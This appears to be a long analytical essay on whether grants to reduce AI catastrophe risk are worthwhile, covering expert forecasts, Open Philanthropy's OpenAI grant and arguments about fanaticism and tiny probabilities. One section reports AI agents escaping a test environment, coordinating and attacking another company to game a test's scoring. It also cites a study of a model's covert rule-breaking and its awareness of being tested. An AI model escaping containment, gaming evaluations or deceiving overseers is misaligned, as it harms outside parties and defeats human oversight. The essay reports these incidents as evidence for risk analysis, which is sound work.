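If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, grants need to reduce it only slightly to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can reject them without asking what the money would pay for. So a high probability of catastrophe makes it easier for a grant to do a great deal of good, but doesn't show that it will.

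### The same estimate after the 2011 adjustment

The $125-a-life estimate is the kind of rough but spectacular figure that Karnofsky distrusted in 2011. The log-normal version of his formula shows roughly how far to discount it.

In powers of ten, an estimate of 40 times the benchmark of $5,000 a life is 1.6 above it. Suppose the donor's prior is centred on the benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about 95% of projects are between a tenth as good and ten times as good. Suppose also that the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1.5, which means such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 30. The weight on the estimate is then 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1.5²), or 10%. A tenth of 1.6 is 0.16, and 10<sup>0.16</sup> is about 1.4, so the adjusted estimate is about 1.4 times the benchmark.

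The adjustment therefore shrinks the grants' advantage from 40 times the benchmark to 1.4 times, or about $3,500 a life. If the prior's standard deviation is 1 instead, the weight rises to 31% and the adjusted median to 3.1 times the benchmark, or about $1,600 a life.

However, a prior centred on the benchmark is generous. GiveWell recommends nets because they are much better than most of what it has examined, so a typical project should be worse. The table shows the results for a prior centred on a tenth of the benchmark.

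| Centre of the prior | Standard deviation, in powers of ten | Adjusted median | Adjusted expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| The benchmark | 1 | 3.1 | 19 |
| A tenth of the benchmark | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| A tenth of the benchmark | 1 | 0.63 | 4.0 |

With the narrow prior in the third row, the nets are clearly better. In the last row, the grants are probably worse than the nets but have four times the expected value, because the wide prior gives a small probability to enormous successes. A risk-neutral donor, as Karnofsky said he was, would choose the grants. So the adjustment greatly lowers the estimate but doesn't settle which to fund. None of these results is a Pascal's mugging, since the payoff is saving the world's present population and the reduction in risk is one in 10,000 before the adjustment.

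All four rows also leave out the possibility of harm, which, as Ord had objected, a log-normal distribution can't represent.

### Grants that raise the risk

In the coin story, the stranger either makes the coin land heads or does nothing, but a reader pointed out to Thornley that AI safety work can also cause a catastrophe. Most people in the field seem to think some respected projects are making things worse, but they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that a donor should take this into account.

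The difference a grant makes is then the chance that it averts a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. Suppose the $100 million has a 3 in 10,000 chance of averting extinction and a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing it. The net reduction is one in 10,000, as in the illustration. If the chance of causing extinction is instead 3 in 10,000, the grants save nobody in expectation, and if it is 4 in 10,000, they cause 800,000 deaths in expectation. A donor would need to know both chances quite precisely to be sure that the grants are worth making.

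### The seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's best-known grant in the field shows how hard it can be to estimate how much a grant reduces the probability of catastrophe. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit that mostly worked on advancing AI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with one other member. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, although it thought the money would probably do some good too. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was willing "to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

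Open Philanthropy did not estimate that chance, or the chance of doing harm. It planned to review whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Critics objected at once. In April 2017 Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that $30 million was too little to matter to an organization with a billion dollars in pledges, so OpenAI must have been getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement instead. He added in the comments that if the money did matter, the grant would be expanding an organization he believed was increasing the risk from AI. One reader replied that OpenAI had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, and showed no sign of needing anyone's approval. Another pointed out that pledges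 aren't cash. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which suggests that the grant's $10 million a year covered nearly a third of its costs.

According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, neither Tuna and Moskovitz nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. A later comment from the funders' side put the chance that OpenAI needed the grant to get started at effectively zero. According to the comment, the grant most likely delayed OpenAI's next round of fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, which might even have slowed AI development slightly.

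People who agreed that AI was dangerous still disagreed about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In a 2023 EA Forum discussion, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one participant called it quite likely Open Philanthropy's best grant, because a board seat made OpenAI easier to influence. Another replied that if the grant had sped up the race between AI companies by even 0.001%, it could have done more harm than good. The first thought that speed-up would be an excellent trade for a 5% increase in OpenAI's attention to alignment (making AI do what people intend). But he also estimated that people with effective altruist motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though he didn't think the grant was responsible for most of them. The second participant thought the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the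 benefit of the 5% increase, but was so unsure that a decent argument could have changed their mind.

Karnofsky defended the grant in his January 2023 interview. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

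That influence didn't last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because of a conflict of interest, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 the board, which by then included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. At the time, a participant in the EA Forum discussion thought there was a substantial chance that the decision would prove to be an enormously harmful blunder, and some chance that it would be one of the best ever made.

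The outcome counts against the grant, since the board seat did not give Open Philanthropy's allies lasting control. But it doesn't show that the grant was a bad bet in 2017, or settle whether AI would be more or less dangerous today without it. If informed people can't agree on whether the $30 million raised or lowered the risk, donors should be wary of any estimate that assumes such grants can only help.

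In September 2026 Christiano, one of Karnofsky's two housemates at OpenAI, made a similar bet that involved no money. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined the nonprofit's board because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He said joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour outsiders can verify.

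## How good is the evidence for the probabilities?

Karnofsky's staff published an overview of AI risk in August 2015, before he had settled on a probability. He and his colleagues then saw "extreme uncertainty about the situation", combined with plausibility and very large stakes, as a reason to prepare. That is close to the reasoning he had criticised since 2010. His later estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 strengthened the case, but he gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe or for the difference his grants would make. By his 2011 rules of thumb, any estimate of these three quantities deserves more trust if independent lines of evidence support it, if its likely error is small, and if similar claims have turned out to be right.

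### Transformative AI by 2036

The closest recent match to Karnofsky's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In spring 2026 the panellists predicted how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and an 11% chance to level 10, or a 35% chance of a change at least comparable to agriculture. The superforecasters' answers add up to about 32%.

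Karnofsky's definition also covers a change as large as the industrial revolution, so part of the 35% that experts gave to level 8 might count too. But the panel's deadline was four years later than his.

The panel was more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute defined this as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance by 2036 is somewhat lower.

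This definition is stricter than Karnofsky's in some ways and looser in others. Karnofsky would have called AI transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a revolutionary technology, or if it made surveillance or autonomous weapons powerful enough to change civilization. It would not have to be able to do every office job. But his alternative test, doing most of the world's jobs, includes much physical work that the Institute's definition leaves out.

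Weaker definitions give much higher probabilities. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought such exams couldn't even show whether AI would replace workers.

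The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that three of the project's researchers moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, and that two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but these reversals are a good reason not to treat any particular date as robust. Karnofsky's claim is easier to defend because it only puts a lower limit on a probability.

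Forecasters' recent record doesn't suggest that they exaggerate AI progress. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that, in a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. In spring 2026, the median expert in the LEAP survey expected that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to that forecast. These are only two cases, and passing tests isn't the same as transforming an economy. But neither case shows forecasters overestimating progress, whereas GiveWell had usually found charities' estimates too optimistic.

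The evidence also comes from more people than the three friends who advised Karnofsky in 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks among its experts. These 277 people follow much of the same news, so their forecasts are far from independent. They also disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

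Karnofsky's 10% has still held up well. Forecasts that use definitions close to his are two or three times as high, so if they were too high by that factor, the probability would be around 10%.

### Catastrophe, if such AI arrives

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Many outlets reported his remark, including the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a number sounds scientific although no data support it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" but thought 10% was not unreasonable, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence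 Could Kill Humans* (2026).

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists famous people's estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, which range from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Karnofsky at 50%. The figures come from Wikipedia and similar compilations, and the people listed defined "doom" differently, some as extinction and others as a permanent loss of human control.

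In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 10% and their mean 18%. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2% among 1,321 people asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

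The estimates behind the averages vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard survey that shows how much this could matter. People attending an event on the subject answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before it began, and their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers'. The slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but so may the fact that the audience had chosen to attend.

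LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 comes closest to estimating the probability that Karnofsky left out. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years, under each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers.

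| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote only that the likelihood of a catastrophic accident was not high. The expert survey defines a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. For the rapid scenario, the median expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by the end of the century, and a 15% chance of one from any cause. These probabilities are not minute, but a catastrophe of that size could still fall far short of extinction.

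Probability estimates can vary enormously with the definition of "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers after seeing what others think. It counted a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion, as catastrophic. According to the researchers' summary, *New paper*, 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. The study's definition may help explain why these figures are so much higher than LEAP's 1% by 2030.

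Discussion has done little to bring the two sides together. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Few changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute then assembled 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in their general worldviews.

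A donor who trusts both groups equally should put the chance at about 10%, the average of the two. Even if he is 90% sure that the sceptics are right, the weighted average is still about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the group he thinks is probably wrong. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He estimated the risk from out-of-control AI at 1.6% and thought it more likely than not that the true figure was under 3%. The average is still the right number for a risk-neutral donor. But Karnofsky distrusted decisions in which almost the whole result comes from one doubtful model, as it does here.

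So the estimates of catastrophe do less well on his tests than the forecasts of transformative AI. Several groups of respondents put the probability at 1% or more, but their answers rest on similar arguments, and thoughtful people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. There is also no track record of similar forecasts to check.

### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the researchers running the test hadn't known what was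 happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

The attack closely resembles the kind of accident Karnofsky worried about in 2016, in which a system pursues its goal in an unforeseen way. It is also strong evidence against his 2012 hope that advanced AI would be a tool like Google Maps. It showed that agents can coordinate, escape a test environment and damage outsiders without their makers knowing, so nobody has to argue this from theory anymore.

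The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and breaking into one company falls far short of defeating every attempt to stop them. How much a donor should change his mind depends on what he expected. Suppose he had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and thinks an incident like this is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes's rule, his probability rises to about 9.5%. If he thinks such an incident is equally likely in either world, it stays at 5%.

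Nobody can extrapolate from past AI incidents to the probability of extinction either. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, considers counting the deaths AI has caused so far, as analysts do with terrorist attacks. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would apply to existing AI, not the future systems that people are worried about.

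### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers. A scientist can work from a theory, as with asteroids, where records of thousands of small impacts and data from nuclear tests help estimate the danger of a large one. Otherwise people must rely on a forecaster's judgement. AI extinction has no comparable past events and no theory of that kind. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that participants in the 2022 tournament wrote, they found ordinary speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do.

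They argue that a good track record may not make up for this, because someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can still have an excellent record. They compare two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, even for events with one chance in a million. If their forecasts cover events of every probability, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster has the higher score under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

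The example's numbers exaggerate the difficulty. If you looked only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%, a couple of thousand would be enough to show that they happen about half as often as he predicted. But nobody has thousands of events similar to an AI catastrophe to examine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. This explanation fits the experts in the 2022 tournament better than the superforecasters, since 42% of the experts had been to effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

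Much of their case doesn't apply to a foundation. They argue that a government must be able to justify its decisions to people whose freedom it restricts, and that a guess isn't enough. A philanthropist spends his own money, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. But their doubts about accuracy still apply to him. If he can't tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, he can't tell whether a grant that removes a given share of it is worth the money.

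Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that stating probabilities lets everyone see who has been right about AI progress. She saw them as one tool to use alongside others, such as scenario planning. Her reply is a good defence of forecasting what AI will be able to do, which Narayanan and Kapoor also thought worthwhile, but a weaker defence of forecasting extinction.

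A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had a better reply, which was that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor were confident that restricting AI development would make existential risk worse, although by their own argument nobody can estimate that risk. They wanted policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the danger is large. A donor likewise has to decide whether to give even if he refuses to name a probability, and if he gives nothing he is betting that the grants would do too little good.

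The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised a different part of the calculation, the value placed on the distant future. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries on average if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, while leaving later centuries' risk unchanged, adds f times the value of one century, whatever the risk per century is. Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore add the value of one century. So a high risk of extinction makes a grant look less valuable in the long run than people tend to assume, unless the risk later falls and stays low.

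Many people who worry about AI believe that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives the arrival of advanced AI. If the risk dropped to 0.01% per century after this one, the future would be worth about 10,000 centuries to the survivors. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the risk will drop like this. His argument matters most to donors who count vast future populations. It hardly affects the estimate of $125 a life for a one-in-10,000 reduction in risk, because that estimate counts only people now alive.

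### Does funded work reduce the danger?

We can't answer this question from surveys of the danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor explained the difficulty with the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If a mission were certain to deflect it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be absurd. The sensible baseline is what would happen if nobody acted. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems reliable and controllable anyway in order to sell them.

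Forecasts of catastrophe include guesses about how people will respond. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity. A low forecast may therefore assume that safety work succeeds, so a donor would be wrong to take it as a sign that the work is unnecessary.

The panel's two scenarios suggest how much the speed of AI development could matter. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is eight percentage points lower if progress is slow than if it is rapid. If slowing AI down would cause that difference, it would save at least 64 million lives in expectation, since a catastrophe in the survey kills at least 800 million people. To match the roughly 20,000 lives that $100 million would save if spent on bed nets, the same amount in grants would need a one in 3,200 chance of turning a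 rapid world into a slow one. That probability isn't Pascalian, but I made up the target, and I know of no evidence on whether grants reach it. Slowing AI down would also mean losing some of its benefits, including any lives it would have saved.

Laboratory studies can measure narrower effects of safety research. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a new kind of training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may account for part of the improvement, and some serious failures remained. The study shows that safety research can change how a model behaves under test. To conclude that a grant for such research lowers the chance of catastrophe, a donor must also assume that the improvement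 lasts outside the laboratory, that it carries over to much more capable systems, and that companies wouldn't have made it without the grant.

The attack on Hugging Face is a reason for caution about the first two assumptions, since it happened at the same company ten months later. It also shows the field being useful, because the public knows much of what happened thanks to investigations by METR and Redwood, nonprofits of a kind that hardly existed in 2015.

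People who do the work believe it helps. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania. His colleague Mary Phuong advised viewers of the same interview series to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. By Karnofsky's standards, the estimate of how much the work helps is the weakest of the three. The supporting evidence comes largely from people inside the field, and Wiblin's two guesses about what one career could achieve differed by a factor of at least 60. Nobody can credit a past grant with preventing an AI catastrophe.

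The value of another grant also depends on how much others are spending. By Karnofsky's count, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year in 2015, and Musk had just given $10 million. AI companies now employ their own safety teams, and governments have begun to intervene. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

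Karnofsky once guessed that spending ten times as much on a cause such as AI risk would achieve only about twice as much. If that pattern holds at every level of spending, an extra dollar does a fifth as much good once spending has grown tenfold, and a twenty-fifth as much once it has grown a hundredfold. A cost of $125 per life saved would rise to $625 in the first case and $3,125 in the second. The higher figure is not far below the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

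The growth of the field is only partly bad news for a new donor. An outside funder can pay for research that company teams may neglect because it would delay a product or embarrass their employer. Researchers can also now experiment on systems that misbehave in ways they once had to imagine, so a dollar may buy more knowledge than it did in 2015.

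## If the chance is tiny, is it a mistake to act on it?

Calling an argument a Pascal's mugging implies that acting on it is a mistake. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal seems obviously wrong to hand over his wallet, but philosophers have had great trouble saying which principle he should have given up. The rules that would have stopped him lead to strange conclusions in other cases.

### The devil's deals

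In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 0.1% chance of failing. You accept, and he offers another swap. Each new ticket multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

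| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | Less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But if you make all 50,000 trades, you give up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

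You could accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This leads to fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness". A fanatic believes that, however tiny the probability, a chance at a large enough payoff is better than any given sure good.

You could instead refuse one of the trades, however many years the devil adds. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity". It commits you to the view that, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight loss of probability.

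You could instead say that every ticket is better than the one before it, but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If you also prefer the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge you a penny for each swap until you are back at the first ticket.

These are the only three options, because if every trade is an improvement and transitivity holds, the last ticket must be better than the first. The devil can make the same offers with lives saved instead of years.

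Refusing a trade out of caution is harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of switching on a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to adjust the machine so that, once switched on, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the rest of the time. A second adjustment changes these to 100,000 and 998, and so on. After 1,000 adjustments, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people and a 90.1% chance of saving nobody. Someone who prefers the original raffle has to reject one of the adjustments, even though each one probably saves ten times as many people if the machine runs, and at worst saves one fewer.

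The most natural way to justify timidity is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. The value of helping people on Earth then depends on how close the universe's total value already is to that limit. If distant galaxies have contained enough happy people, greatly improving the lives of everyone in extreme poverty would add almost no value.

Fanaticism has its own problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. Suppose an expected-value maximizer has tickets for two separate games. Whatever the first ticket wins, he would swap the winnings for the second ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before he played. Beckstead and Thomas show that other fanatics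 face a similar problem. They also show that a fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that even a donor who is fairly sure fanaticism is false has to act like a fanatic if he gives it any credence and handles doubts about his own values by maximizing expected utility.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

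Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues for choosing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over a certain but modest one, a choice most people find absurd. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making vast numbers of happy lives possible. Wilkinson thinks funding it is better, however small the chance, if enough lives are at stake.

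He intuitively disagrees, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. These studies are good reasons to distrust anyone who ignores a 1% chance, but they don't show that people are wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

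Wilkinson's arguments don't assume that people should maximize expected value. One is about scale. Suppose an opponent says that no payoff at odds of one in a billion could be better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If the opponent accepts that some payoff at those odds would be better than saving one person for certain, Wilkinson multiplies the numbers of lives in that choice by 1,000. The probabilities and proportions stay the same, but the opponent must now switch to the sure option. If the opponent instead says that no payoff at those odds would be better than saving one person, then even the smallest certain benefit is at least as good as any payoff at one in a billion. Somewhere between those odds and certainty, there must then be two almost identical probabilities where an immense payoff at the lower one is no better than a trivial payoff at the higher one.

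Someone who believes value has an upper limit can accept the switch, because multiplying the lives by 1,000 then doesn't multiply the value by 1,000. Wilkinson replies that an extra life is worth the same however many people already exist.

### Ignoring small chances

Another way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He points out that people who maximize expected utility in cases like the mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death for nothing.

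One of Monton's arguments is that you only live once. Choosing the highest expected value works out best on average over a long enough series of choices, but nobody lives long enough to have a realistic chance of winning at odds of one in 10 quadrillion. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, and some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. But if all 8 billion people alive each took a separate gamble at one in 10 quadrillion, the chance of even one win would be less than one in a million.

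In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) describes a case where repeating a gamble millions of times still doesn't make a win likely. Satan offers to flip a biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. He repeats the offer every fifty years for a billion years, and the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex. People who maximize expected value accept all 20 million offers, which almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture for everyone on Earth.

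So there is a good case for ignoring some tiny chances, but nobody has found a satisfactory threshold. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future, the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that is the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, which most people ignore. The philosopher Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton thinks the threshold is "subjective within reason".

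The rule also needs a definition of an outcome. In a fair draw for a million different prizes, every result has a chance of one in a million, so a donor with Buffon's threshold would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, "tail discounting", in which people ignore only the most extreme results at either end. A donor with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would dismiss the mugger, but he would still give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of something great enough, which is almost as fanatical. He would also have to say that a chance just below the threshold of creating 10<sup>80</sup> happy lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every precise version of the rule leads to either similarly fanatical verdicts or circular preferences.

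Kosonen considers exploitation an especially difficult problem for people who ignore small chances. Suppose a donor ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 and has a 1 in 20 chance of receiving a legacy. He plans to spend it on a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people, though he could instead save one person for certain. Before he knows whether the money will come, the gamble's overall chance of success is 1 in 20,000, so he ignores it and pays a dollar to commit the legacy to saving one person. If the money comes, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, and he pays another dollar to switch back, which leaves him with his original plan and two dollars poorer. If the money never comes, he has lost one dollar.

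A donor who ignores a possible disaster has no reason to make it less likely. As Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*, such a donor will be indifferent between a small risk of the disaster and a much smaller one. The donor will also refuse to bet on the disaster, whatever the odds.

### Crossing the road

Whether a chance falls below a threshold often depends on how you group your actions. Lewis, the physician who compared work on existential risk with air safety, uses the example of looking both ways before crossing a road. He starts from about 2,000 injuries a year among 70 million people in the UK, assumes one crossing per person per day, and supposes that not looking makes an injury 100 times as likely. On these figures, crossing once without looking carries a risk of injury of about 8 in a million.

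Buffon would have ignored a risk that small. But someone who crosses without looking every day for 60 years has about a 16% chance of injury, and if everyone in the UK did it, there would be about 200,000 injuries a year. A person who applies the threshold to each crossing would never look, even though they would always look if they applied it to the habit. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* makes the same point about existential risk, since a risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute.

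Lewis allowed that chances as small as one in 10<sup>60</sup> might need different treatment. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a blog post about the similar example of seatbelts, accepts that wearing one isn't fanatical but denies that this justifies any sacrifice for a one in a million chance of a huge payoff. That objection is reasonable, because people look before crossing the road knowing they will cross thousands of times and the risks add up, whereas a one-off gamble has only its own small chance of success. The road example shows that a fixed threshold is a bad rule, but not that every long shot is worth taking.

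### Uncertainty about everything else

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a principle called stochastic dominance to reach most of the conclusions that expected value gives in ordinary cases, without accepting the mugger's offer. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

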